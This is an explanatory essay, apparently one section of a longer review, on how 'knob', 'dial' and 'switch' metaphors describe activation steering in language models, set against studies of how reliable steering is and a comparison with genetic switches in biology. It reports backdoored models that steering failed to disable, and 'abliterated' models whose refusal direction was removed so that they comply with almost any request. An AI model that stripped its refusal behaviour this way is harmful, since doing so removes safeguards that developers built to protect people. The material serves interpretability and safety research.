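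The demonstration has also become teaching material. In *Model Steering*, a class exercise, students add a vector for the Eiffel Tower so that the model speaks as a "large metal structure". Neither Willison nor the UCSF lab called the feature a knob, dial or switch, so their retellings spread the most famous example of steering without the words now often used to describe the method.

### From features to products

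Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, offered feature steering to software developers. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, made the case for it in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, published in November 2024. He promised "reliable controls" and described users who "adjust sliders" to set how an assistant communicates. In other examples, a user could increase the number of balloons in an image by 20%, or a song's classical-music feature by 30%.

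Thirty per cent more of a feature is a control setting, which any program can apply by multiplying, whereas twenty per cent more balloons is a result. Getting from ten balloons to twelve requires calibration, because someone has to know how much to change the feature. Readers who see the examples side by side can easily assume that the setting and the result change together. For language models, the post's evidence is a chart of average response length at different strengths of a conciseness feature. The chart shows how average length responds to the control, but not whether the shorter answers were still correct.

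The post states that steering cannot give a model new knowledge, for which it recommends fine-tuning, and that steering is meant to supplement prompting rather than replace it. It doesn't discuss steered text becoming incoherent or changing in unintended ways. In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice that it had withdrawn the demonstration and the programming interface. Companies retire products for many reasons, so the notice isn't evidence that the controls failed.

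That month Goodfire also published a more ambitious essay, Thomas McGrath's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, about steering a model during training. It borrows an image from Amodei, who had compared AI to a bus that nobody can stop but that people can try to steer. McGrath thinks the situation is worse, because people steer only once every few hours, using a fogged-up rear-view mirror, and "the steering wheel isn't properly connected". Like the knob and the dial, the steering wheel is a control metaphor, but McGrath uses it to describe a lack of control. He argues that developers train a model, test it, adjust the recipe and train again, but cannot correct the model's course during training.

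To explain what a connected wheel would do, the essay gives the example of a model trained on correct arithmetic written in the voice of a pirate. The model gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. McGrath proposes breaking each training update into labelled features, then keeping the arithmetic and discarding the pirate speech. Simply deleting the pirate direction from the update fails because the model finds another way to learn the habit, but the essay says that other algorithms can make the selection. It adds that present techniques work on relatively simple behaviours, and that the meaning of a model's components can drift during training, so the labels go out of date. This drift makes the components unlike an ordinary knob, whose function stays the same while someone turns it.

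In April 2026, Goodfire's chief executive spoke in MIT Technology Review of "exposing the knobs and dials" when describing Silico, the company's tool for developing models. "Exposing" implies that the controls are already inside the model and only need uncovering. The product page, Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, compares model development to programming. It invites customers to "understand and debug" their models and presents Silico's automated research assistant as a "model neuroscientist". In 2020, *Towards Neural Programming Interfaces* had already made a similar comparison with programming, describing content control as being able to "command a network" to include or avoid a word, topic or style.

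Press coverage of Goodfire has not always used the language of control. A November 2026 headline in The Information, *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, presented the startup's technology as a way to read models. According to the article, OpenAI's leaders had spoken with Goodfire while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches, a problem that calls for explanation before control.

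### Knobs on other objects

Engineers have long used "knob" for any setting they can adjust, and the word has this looser sense in much of the technical record. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) describes a text generator that refines a continuous internal state before committing to words, and lists five "control knobs" that act on that state. One sets how fast the state moves towards the model's prediction at each step. The researchers tested a range of speeds, and at the best setting, words that organise a text, such as "however", became about three times as frequent. Slower movement made the text incoherent, and faster movement removed the benefit of refining it.

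That knob is labelled with its effect on the machinery rather than with a concept, and the reader learns where it stops working. Calling it a knob therefore claims less than calling a deception feature a knob would. People also use the word for methods that don't touch a model's internals. At least one tester of Goodfire's steering has concluded that ordinary prompting is still the most reliable control knob.

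Sometimes the control is a real object on a screen. In *DimSteer*, the writing tool discussed earlier, the user sets the steering coefficient with a slider. The program multiplies the coefficient by the size of the current activation, so at a setting of 0.1 the added push is one-tenth as large as the activation at every token. In the developers' tests, steering at layers 18 to 24 visibly changed the text while keeping it fluent and on task, and they chose layer 21. The interface shows the user only the slider, not the scaling or the choice of layer.

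Control words have also spread to the names of software commands. *Dialz* (2025) is a toolkit for making and applying steering vectors, and the command that applies them is "set_control". In the toolkit's example, the user passes this command a sycophancy vector and the number 1. Researchers type a control word whenever they use the command to steer a model, even if their papers contain no control words.

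### Other images of control

Some people who want control doubt that existing models have knobs to expose. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), the company Guide Labs calls current ways of controlling models "blunt instruments". Nguyen argues that researchers use sparse autoencoders and similar methods to look for controllable concepts in models that may never have had them. Guide Labs instead built Steerling-8B, a model whose every prediction has to pass through a layer of labelled concepts, which Nguyen calls an "algebraic handle". On this view, engineers have to design good controls into a model, as they do with a radio.

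Nguyen's post gives figures for the claim. Across 2,000 samples covering 100 concepts, steering raised the average score for expressing the intended concept from 0.015 to 0.783, as judged by another language model. The score for text quality fell by 16%. The post concludes that steering doesn't seriously sacrifice text quality to express the concept. A reader who needs the text might consider a 16% loss serious, but the post reports the figures, so readers can dispute its conclusion.

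Some control words come from medicine. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied steering "at the same dose" while a model answered a questionnaire about risk and while it performed a risk-taking task. They found that the internal directions that changed what the model said about its risk-taking were largely separate from those that changed what it did. Like "dial", "dose" implies adjustable strength, but people expect a drug to have side effects, to affect patients differently and to become harmful in excess. These expectations fit the known problems of steering better than the expectations people have of a dial. However, "dose" can also suggest that someone has established a safe amount.

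A control word can also appear in a report that the control failed. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues wrote that they had "tried to switch off the backdoors" in 16 models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They steered the models along a direction that earlier research had suggested for detecting such behaviour, but this worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user worried about a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger. The post reports these failures in its opening summary, so readers learn about them when they encounter the control word.

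### Technical and popular wording

The clearest difference between technical and popular texts lies in the kind of limit they mention.

| Text | Main readers | Control words | What they refer to | Limit stated nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2017 | General public | "direct dial" | One unit's value | Weaker results on text unlike reviews |
| Bau and colleagues, 2018 | Researchers | "on and off" | Sets of units | Objects depend on several units |
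| Gandikota and colleagues, 2023 | Researchers and artists | "sliders", "precise control" | An adapter's multiplier | One slider may change other attributes |
| Anthropic, 2024 | General public | "tune", "turn up" | A feature's strength | Irrelevant mentions and jarring behaviour |
| Goodfire, 2024 | Software developers | "reliable controls", "sliders" | Features | No new knowledge |
| *Projected Autoregression*, 2026 | Researchers | "control knobs" | Settings of a text generator | Incoherent text at slow settings |
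| Harabor and colleagues, 2026 | Online AI safety community | "switch off" | Backdoors | No reliable success |

The research papers tend to describe faults in the control itself, such as changing a second attribute or ruining the text at some settings. OpenAI and Goodfire mostly described where their methods don't apply. Readers of those posts learn that the control has limits, but not that it may work unevenly within them. Anthropic was an exception, since it told the public that its model brought up the Golden Gate Bridge even when it wasn't relevant.

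Technical writers are also more likely to name the quantity they adjust, such as a multiplier or a speed, while popular writers more often name the behaviour the adjustment is meant to produce. *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME on 5 November 2026, describes a training technique. The article's summary calls the technique a promising way of "discouraging AI models from cheating". "Discouraging" is much weaker than "control", and someone who reads only the headline sees the stronger word. Editors often write the headlines at newspapers and magazines, so the difference may arise after the reporter has finished.

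Research papers, however, can also sound more confident in their abstracts than in later sections. Turner and colleagues say in their abstract that performance is preserved, but report reduced fluency in their results. Gandikota and colleagues use the phrase "precise control" in their abstract, but describe entangled attributes in their methods section. OpenAI's post first describes a direct dial, then, on the same page, phenomena that are "more mysterious than clear." How much caution readers encounter may therefore depend as much on how far they read as on which kind of text they choose.

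### Frequency and influence

These texts are a hand-picked sample. Searching for words like "knob" favors papers that use them over papers that describe steering in plain mathematics. The sample therefore can't show what share of writing about steering contains control words or whether that share is rising.

Even a count can mislead if it leaves out the total number of papers. Suppose, with invented figures, 40 out of 1,000 papers on steering used a control metaphor in one year and 200 out of 8,000 three years later. The number of such papers would have grown fivefold while their share fell from 4% to 2.5%. People would also have to read the passages to separate claims about deception from mentions of on-screen sliders and ordinary engineering settings. Joshi and colleagues' review of the wording of interpretability papers is a useful model, although it did not count control metaphors.

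Influence is even harder to establish, because a later text may use the same word without having taken it from an earlier one. A few retellings can be traced to a source. The review that recast units as switches was describing GAN Dissection, and vgel used "control vector" while summarizing a named paper. "Knob" and "dial" are such common names for adjustable settings that OpenAI's researchers in 2017 and Goodfire's chief executive in 2026 could easily have chosen them independently.

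## Experiments on models: do steered features behave like controls?

Users of Golden Gate Claude saw one feature at a single strength. Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported a harder test of the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in which researchers turned 29 features related to social bias and political ideology up and down and measured the effects. Other groups have since tested more of the properties that control metaphors imply, mostly on smaller models whose weights anyone can download.

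### Usable range and side effects

Anthropic tested the model at nine steering strengths between −20 and 20, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, to check whether steering had damaged its general abilities. Accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range, in some cases until the model became unusable. A second exam, on medical research, gave similar results. All 29 features had the same range, which surprised the researchers and would let a developer use one scale for every control.

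Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that a feature that did nothing would pass the same check. The exams can show where steering does little harm, but not where it works. To find where it works, Anthropic measured the model's opinions and biases while steering between −5 and 5. Turning up a feature labelled "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and turning up "left-wing political ideologies" lowered it by 47% (these figures appear to be percentage points). A feature about immigration, however, changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%, so the range was safe for all the features but useful for only some.

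Steering also had large off-target effects. The pro-life feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, more than five times the effect of the feature about immigration, although the pro-life feature didn't appear to be active on texts about immigration. Anthropic suggests that the concepts may be correlated inside the model. Turning the "gender bias awareness" feature up from −5 to 5 raised the model's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%. A user might have expected "awareness" to reduce bias. Anthropic tentatively suggests that the feature made the model overemphasise gender in its answers, which counted as bias on the test.

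Two features worked roughly as a company might hope. Turning up "multiple perspectives and balance" or "neutrality and impartiality" tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories of the test. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without making the model's answers to the bias questions less accurate, though the overall bias score fell by only about 3%. Anthropic found these two features among 29 candidates, so part of the improvement could be luck, and new questions would be a fairer test.

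All these measurements come from multiple-choice questions. Harabor and colleagues, who tried to remove backdoors by steering, found that such benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. Anthropic read some written answers at different steering strengths and saw a similar decline at the extremes, but it didn't measure whether the safe range was as wide for written answers as for multiple-choice questions. It also steered the model both while it read each question and while it answered, so some of the side effects may have come from changes in how the model processed the question.

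### Whether the labels are right

Anthropic concluded from the bias study that a feature's label does not reliably predict its effects. Turning up a feature won't necessarily produce the behaviour suggested by the texts that activate it.

Ronge and colleagues looked for mismatches in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They used published sparse autoencoders for all 32 layers, each with about 32,000 features, and labels written by another language model. They first confirmed that steering can work as Anthropic had described. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on English, German and Japanese texts about coffee. The unsteered model completed "My favorite drink is" with "a margarita", but it chose coffee when this feature was set to a strength of 2. Steering also worked with more abstract features. One labelled as regret, mourning and sadness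 turned a cheerful sentence about summer into a sorrowful one, and another made the model answer a question about photosynthesis with a labelled list.

Other labels were wrong. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", because it responded to the letters "coff". One labelled "Morocco" responded to "morsel" and "morals". A feature supposedly about exposure to hazards was just as active on text about a photographer adjusting the exposure of a picture.

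The coffin feature is still a consistent control. When the researchers turned it down to −20 and asked the model to finish a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature reliably suppresses words that begin with "coff", so a developer who renamed it would have a working control, though not a very useful one. The risk is that a developer will choose the feature by its label without testing it on sentences about funerals.

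Choosing between similar labels is also difficult. Layer 18 contained five features whose labels mentioned coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". For each feature, the researchers picked ten words or phrases that fitted its label better than the other four labels. If the labels captured real differences, each feature should have been the most active of the five on its own list. Only two were. The wine-and-coffee feature responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" alone.

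Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so nobody can infer from their study what share of labels is wrong. They argue that even a few easily found failures matter if people want to use the method where safety is critical. That is a reasonable objection to trusting labels without checking them, but it is weaker against a developer who treats each label as a guess and tests it.

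A better label might come from what a unit does to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) try this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which studies single neurons, a unit many researchers had given up on. When a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the model's activations, so it resembles a steering vector that the model applies to itself. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John, but one based on its output would, and the two uses would no longer look unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

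Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a related result that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. The company asks readers to treat this as preliminary, like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting. If it holds up, developers could rule out many features as controls before testing them.

### Direction and steadiness

Even a correctly labelled vector may have the opposite of the intended effect. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. They used three models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters and five concepts: truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness and corrigibility, which is a model's willingness to accept correction. For each head, they computed a steering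 vector as the difference between two averages and measured how well it detected the concept. They then steered the heads whose vectors detected the concept best, one at a time, at more than 40 strengths.

Some vectors that were excellent at detecting a concept steered the model away from it. Given one answer that showed wealth-seeking and one that didn't, a vector in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B would rank them correctly 97% of the time. Yet each time the researchers increased the vector's strength, the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers fell. They found such inverted vectors for every combination of model and concept they tried.

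An inverted vector can be a good control for someone who knows it is inverted, just as people can use a tap that turns the wrong way. A developer who doesn't know could do harm by subtracting a vector that detects a dangerous tendency almost perfectly, since this might strengthen the tendency. The developer couldn't tell this from the vector's accuracy as a monitor.

Torop and colleagues also found a way to predict the direction without generating any text. They steered one head and measured how heads in later layers responded. With ordinary vectors, the later heads mostly responded as if the concept were present, and with inverted vectors as if it were absent. The sign of this response correctly classified 82% of 90 vectors.

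The researchers used the check to repair inference-time intervention, an older method that steers many heads at once on the assumption that every good detector works in the expected direction. Reversing the heads that the check identified as inverted improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen. Because the researchers chose equal numbers of strong ordinary and strong inverted vectors, the 90 vectors can't be used to estimate how common inversion is, and the check may do worse on less clear-cut cases. But the improvements suggest that inverted heads are common enough to weaken a method that doesn't correct for them.

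Each higher setting of a control should also give more of the labelled quantity, but Ronge and colleagues give examples where this seems to fail. In one, they asked Llama to complete "My favorite sport is" while turning up a feature about tennis.

| Strength | Favourite sport in the completion |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseball |
| 1 | Soccer |
| 2 | Tennis |

Steering with a feature about coffee and health at a strength of 5 made the model give coffee as its favourite drink. At 6 and 8 it gave "a simple cup of hot tea" instead, and at 8 its grammar began to break down. Steering with a feature labelled "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at strengths of 2, 5 and 10, but never to a pigeon.

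These examples are hard to interpret because each shows only one completion per setting, and the model picks words partly at random. At a strength of 1, the tennis feature may have raised the probability of "tennis" without the word appearing in the output, in which case the control was steady but its effect wasn't visible yet. Measuring the probability of "tennis" at each strength would show whether this happened. A user who reads only the text, though, still sees soccer when the tennis feature is set to 1.

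### Consistency across inputs

An average can hide the difference between steering that works on some inputs and has the opposite effect on others. In a hypothetical example, steering raises a score by 2 on seven prompts and lowers it by 1 on three, so the average rises by (14 − 3)/10 = 1.1. A chart of the average at different steering strengths could still make the feature look like a reliable dial.

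Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), looked at the individual prompts. He tested Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model from 2023, on 36 sets of questions about behaviours such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Each question had two answers, one of which showed the behaviour. For each behaviour, he computed a steering vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

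His measure was the difference between the scores the model gave to the two answers before it turned them into probabilities:

m = score(answer that shows the behaviour) − score(other answer)

Steering succeeds on a prompt if it raises m. If m falls from 2 to 1.5, the prompt counts as a failure even though the model still prefers the same answer.

Steering lowered m on about a third of all prompts, ranging from 3% for one behaviour to 50% for another. A vector with no systematic effect would lower m on about half the prompts, so for the worst behaviours steering was little better than chance. For the six behaviours that responded best, the average rise in m was between about 2 and 3, but with some ways of building the vectors, m still fell on more than a fifth of the prompts.

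Braun traced much of the variation between behaviours to the examples behind each vector. A steering vector is the average, over all training questions, of the activation with one answer minus the activation with the other. If two questions give differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), which is almost as long as either. If they give (1, 3) and (1, −3), most of each cancels out, and the average is only (1, 0).

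| Differences | Length of each | Average | Length of the average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | 3.16 | (3, 0) | 3 | 1.05 |
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | 3.16 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3.16 |

In Braun's data, this ratio was about 2 for the most easily steered behaviours and above 4 for the hardest. A single vector is a fair summary of what separates the two answers only when the differences agree. Otherwise, adding the same vector to every activation is too simple a correction. Behaviours were also easier to steer when the activations for the two answers formed clearly separate groups.

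He then tried to get better vectors by adding instructions and examples to the training questions. He compared seven ways of writing the questions, and the resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions. None was clearly best, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that the vectors fail because of how the model represents those behaviours, and that better-written training questions won't fix the problem.

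Encouragingly, a developer can measure how well the differences agree before steering anything, and can decide not to offer a control for a behaviour where they conflict. Braun used a single old model and questions with two fixed answers, so the proportion of one third may not apply to current models or to ordinary conversation. He cites earlier work in which vectors had smaller effects when the instructions around the question changed, but he didn't test this himself.

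### What a model says and what it does

A control called "risk-taking" could change how a model describes itself, how it acts, or both. Kocielnik and colleagues measured the two separately in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured self-description with a general personality test and a questionnaire about willingness to take risks, and behaviour with two games from psychology. In one game, the player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how far to pump up a balloon. Going further can earn more but increases the chance of a loss.

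The researchers built steering vectors in nine ways. Some came from descriptions of a person, such as someone who "seeks thrills and adventure", some from instructions for playing a particular game, and some from the model's own choices in the games. Adding almost any large vector changes a model's answers a little, so they also steered the models in random directions. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations beyond the average for the random directions.

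| Source of the steering vector | Changed behaviour | Changed self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a person's traits | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 tests | Little effect |
| Instructions for a game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

Vectors built from trait descriptions made the models call themselves risk-takers but didn't make them take risks, even at higher steering strengths. Vectors built from the models' own choices changed their behaviour, typically by 42 standard deviations, but not how they described themselves. These vectors kept only 7% of their effect on behaviour when the researchers moved them from one game to the other, so they controlled how a model played a particular game rather than its general appetite for risk.

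Instructions appeared to be the exception, since they changed both. But an instruction to take risks in the card game is also an instruction to turn over many cards, and a vector built from it may simply push the model towards larger quantities. When the researchers removed the directions associated with such cues, the instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, while the vectors built from the models' own choices kept 74%.

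The directions for self-description and behaviour were nearly at right angles, so the researchers could combine them. Adding one vector of each kind moved self-description and behaviour the same way in 91% of cases. Reversing the self-description vector moved them in opposite directions in 77% of cases, so a model could describe itself as cautious while playing recklessly. Controls that interfere so little with each other might be useful to an engineer, but calling either one "risk-taking" is misleading. An auditor who turned down a vector with that label and then gave the model a questionnaire could see the expected improvement even though the model's behaviour had not changed.

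The games are very different from the decisions an AI agent makes when handling money or running software, and other traits may work differently. But the comparison with random directions makes the result more convincing than demonstrations that compare a steered model only with an unsteered one.

### Switching a behaviour off

Harabor and colleagues tried and failed to switch off backdoors by steering models with up to 8 billion parameters. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the model. A direction derived from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect such behaviour did no better than random directions.

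Their post also mentions a case where removing a direction does act much like a switch. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed the direction associated with refusal so that the model agrees to almost any request. People have downloaded some of these models millions of times. This is good evidence that a single direction can have a large and general effect on behaviour, though here removing it disables a behaviour that developers added for safety.

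Refusal occurs on many requests, so researchers can easily collect examples of it and check whether an intervention turned it off. They can't do either for a backdoor until they find its trigger. Developers also need a method of turning off a backdoor to work almost every time, because an attacker can keep trying until it fails.

### Steering compared with prompting

Users can already control a model simply by telling it what to do. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built AxBench, a benchmark that compares steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on the same tasks. The steering methods included sparse autoencoders and vectors trained on labelled examples. In two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, prompting beat every steering method available at the time, and fine-tuning came second.

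Anthropic had found a less one-sided result a few months earlier. In a small comparison on questions about abortion and immigration, which the company called limited, prompting produced the intended effects about as well as feature steering did and had comparable side effects. Neither study supports the idea that steering a model's internal features automatically gives finer control than prompting it.

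Prompting has some of the same faults. When Kocielnik and colleagues tried it instead of steering, the methods ranked in a similar order, so the gap between words and behaviour wasn't specific to steering. Unlike steering vectors, prompts also take up space in the model's context. And for some purposes, a prompt can't replace steering. For example, a researcher who wants to know how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test can't just tell it that there is no test, because the instruction might arouse suspicion.

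More recent work has narrowed the gap between steering methods. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected single neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used the neurons' output vectors to steer open-weight models. The neurons steered behaviour "about as well as trained methods". This is a strong result because the neurons are already in the model and need no labelled examples or additional network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already given a reason to expect neurons to be useful when they found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

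A method that matches trained steering methods may still fall short of prompting, which beat such methods on AxBench. The two results come from different models and tasks, so they can't be combined into a ranking. Still, the model's own neurons may be enough for some purposes, although much of the talk of knobs assumes that researchers must first build a sparse autoencoder to find the controls.

### Controls that respond to the model

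A newer approach replaces the fixed push of ordinary steering with one whose size depends on the current activation. In the best-known example, researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small language model, better at mathematics, and Astra wrote a program that changed some of the smaller model's weights without any training. The researchers presented this as a new way of programming models, but *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW et al., 2026) showed that the change is equivalent to a form of steering.

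Astra had noticed that the small model often got stuck repeating itself. It wrote short pairs of texts, with and without repetition, and used them to find a direction v for looping. The general rule for steering by an amount that depends on the activation is

h' = h + (u · h)v.

Here u is a "sensing vector", and u · h is its reading of the current activation. The rule changes nothing when the reading is 0 and subtracts 3v when it is −3. With a suitable u, the model gets a strong push away from looping when it starts to loop and hardly any at other times.

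The rule explains how a change to the weights can amount to steering. If a layer computes its output as h = Wx, where W is a table of weights and x is the input, then

h' = Wx + v(uᵀWx) = (W + vuᵀW)x.

Replacing W with W + vuᵀW therefore has exactly the same effect on every input as steering that layer's output. ZhiW and colleagues found that Astra's edit was a special case of this kind of steering, and that training the sensing vector further improved the small model's performance in mathematics. They also found that Astra's short artificial examples gave a better direction than the model's real attempts at problems.

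This is favourable evidence for steering because the intervention improved a useful ability, and correct answers in mathematics are easier to check than honesty or fairness. It also addresses the weakness that Braun identified, since one fixed push no longer has to suit every input. But the sensing vector has to detect the right moments, and looping is unusually easy to detect. Storing the rule in the weights also removes the setting that could be turned back to zero, although someone who kept the original weights could restore them.

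Companies can also design a model to be steerable from the start, as Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B. Steering had a large effect in tests of that model, but the figures come from Guide Labs itself and are averages across concepts. They don't show how often steering moved an individual text the wrong way, which was the main problem Braun found.

### The evidence for each property

The table sets the results against the six properties of a good control.

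| Property | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Ronge and colleagues' main coffee feature behaved as labelled. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely added two unrelated concepts at once. | Another "coffee" feature responded to "coffin". In Kocielnik and colleagues' tests, vectors for risk-taking traits changed self-description but not behaviour. |
| Steady response | Torop and colleagues found vectors whose effect changed steadily with strength. | Some of those vectors worked backwards. A tennis feature produced soccer before it produced tennis. |
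| Usable range | All 29 of Anthropic's features shared a range that did little damage to exam scores. | Some features had little effect within that range. Harabor and colleagues found no single push that removed a backdoor across a model family without breaking the model. |
| Little effect on anything else | Anthropic's multiple-perspectives feature lowered several biases without reducing accuracy on the bias test. | Its gender feature changed age bias more than gender bias, and its pro-life feature changed answers about immigration. |
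| Same effect in every context | For the most consistent behaviour that Braun tested, only 3% of prompts moved the wrong way. ZhiW and colleagues improved results by varying the push with the activation. | Across all behaviours, about a third of prompts moved the wrong way. Kocielnik and colleagues' strongest vectors for behaviour lost 93% of their effect in a different game. |
| Reversible | Setting the strength to zero restores the original model. | Earlier steered replies can still influence a conversation, and a change stored in the weights has no zero setting. |

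## Genetic switches in biology: the metaphor, its critics and the comparison with steering

Biologists have described genes as having switches since the 1950s, long enough for both the benefits and the drawbacks of the metaphor to appear. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA, a related molecule that often serves as the template for a protein. A cell expresses a gene when it makes the gene's product. A person's liver and nerve cells carry nearly the same DNA but express different genes, and a bacterium changes which genes it expresses when its food changes. A genetic switch is a mechanism that regulates gene expression and that biologists describe as having on and off states.

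### From railway switches to engineered ones

*Genes, trains and eureka-moments* (Nerlich, 2024) describes an early version of the metaphor. In 1956 the evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley, reviewing a textbook by the embryologist Conrad Waddington, compared certain points in an organism's development to a railway switch, which sends a train along one of two tracks. Huxley stressed that both tracks can be stable. Most people now picture a light switch instead, which starts and stops something. Waddington's own image, published in 1957, was a ball rolling down through branching valleys. The valleys influence the ball's path without fixing it, and the ball can sometimes jump from one valley to another.

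Nerlich also tells how François Jacob, who studied gene regulation in Paris with Jacques Monod, watched his son play with a toy train. The train had only an on/off switch, but the boy could vary its speed by flicking the switch more or less often. In an obituary of Jacob, the biologist Mark Ptashne traced to this observation the important insight that a gene with an on/off control could also produce varying amounts of protein, depending on how often it was on. The idea of a genetic switch therefore included graded results from the start, although the words "on" and "off" don't suggest them.

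In another account of the discovery, National Geographic describes a moment of insight in a Paris cinema. *The Operon as a Conundrum of Gene Dynamics and Biochemical Constraints* reports that Jacob himself stressed a comparison between two living systems. His group studied bacteria that carried a dormant virus, while Monod's group, at the other end of a corridor in the Pasteur Institute, studied an enzyme that bacteria make only when certain sugars are present. The two systems seemed unrelated until the researchers compared them. Philosophers also disagree about the role of intuition. *The discovery of archaea* reports that Kenneth Schaffner thought the researchers deduced their theory from experimental results, while Marcel Weber thought they reached it by one kind of reasoning and justified it by another. The toy train may have helped, but the anecdote can't show that the discovery depended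 on it.

Jacob and Monod's theory, published in June 1961, described the operon, a group of neighbouring genes under shared control, and a repressor that blocks those genes until a chemical signal stops it. Nobody had isolated a repressor, and the switch metaphor did not specify what one was made of. Ptashne told Gitschier (2015), in the interview *Irrepressible*, that Jacob and Monod guessed it was RNA. He recalled that even Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, strongly doubted that a protein could recognise a DNA sequence.

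In the 1960s Ptashne and Nancy Hopkins tried to isolate the repressor of lambda, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. Lambda can either multiply at once and burst its host or insert its DNA into the host's chromosome, where the repressor keeps it dormant. Meanwhile, Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill were looking for the repressor in Monod's system. Both teams expected a cell to contain very little repressor, and they had no chemical reaction that would detect it. Ptashne and Hopkins made a preparation in which the repressor was more radioactive than the impurities, then used a centrifuge to test whether it attached to normal and mutant lambda DNA. The repressor turned out to be a protein that binds to a specific short sequence of DNA.

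Over the following decades, researchers found that the same protein also activates genes, that it binds at several sites, and that a second protein recognises those sites too. Ptashne told Gitschier that these discoveries surprised his group but always fitted into a coherent picture, which made very specific predictions that experiments mostly confirmed. He added that "few biological systems are like that".

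In 2000 Timothy Gardner, Charles Cantor and James Collins built a synthetic switch, the genetic toggle switch. They gave *E. coli* two genes, each making a protein that represses the other. When the first protein is plentiful, the cell makes little of the second, so the first remains plentiful. A pulse of a chemical that disables the dominant protein lets the other build up, and the new state persists after the chemical is gone.

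A simplified version of their model gives the resting levels of the two proteins, u and v, as

u = α/(1 + v²)

v = α/(1 + u²).

Here α is the rate at which the cell makes each protein when nothing represses it. (It has nothing to do with steering strength.) The squares mean that repressor molecules work together, so that repression grows faster than their number. Multiplying out gives u + uv² = α and v + vu² = α, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

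u − v = uv(u − v).

So either the two levels are equal or uv = 1. If uv = 1, the equations also require u + v = α. Two different positive numbers with a product of 1 always have a sum greater than 2, so the levels can differ only if α is greater than 2.

| Production rate α | Stable levels of the two proteins |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.86 and 0.86 |
| 2.5 | 2 and 0.5, or 0.5 and 2 |
| 4 | 3.73 and 0.27, or 0.27 and 3.73 |

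At α = 2.5, the two proteins can also balance at equal levels of about 1.11, but this balance is unstable because any small difference between them grows until one dominates. Without the squares, the levels always end up equal and the circuit isn't a switch. "Switch" here means that the circuit has two stable states under the same conditions, which biologists call bistability, and the model predicts when a circuit will lack it.

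Even a purpose-built switch can be slow. The Scientist's *New molecular switch for genes* describes another design from Collins's group, which combined two ways of blocking a gene because each worked only partially. The switch took about three days to turn fully on or off.

### How the lac operon works

The best-known natural example is the lac operon, which lets *E. coli* feed on the sugar lactose. Two of its genes matter here. One provides the template for permease, a protein that brings lactose into the cell, and the other for β-galactosidase, an enzyme that breaks lactose down. The operon works as follows:

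1. In the absence of lactose, a repressor called LacI sits on the DNA beside the genes and prevents the cell from copying them.
2. LacI occasionally falls off. It usually reattaches quickly, but once in a while the cell copies the genes first and makes a few of the proteins.
3. When lactose becomes available, a cell that has these proteins takes some in and converts part of it into a related sugar, allolactose.
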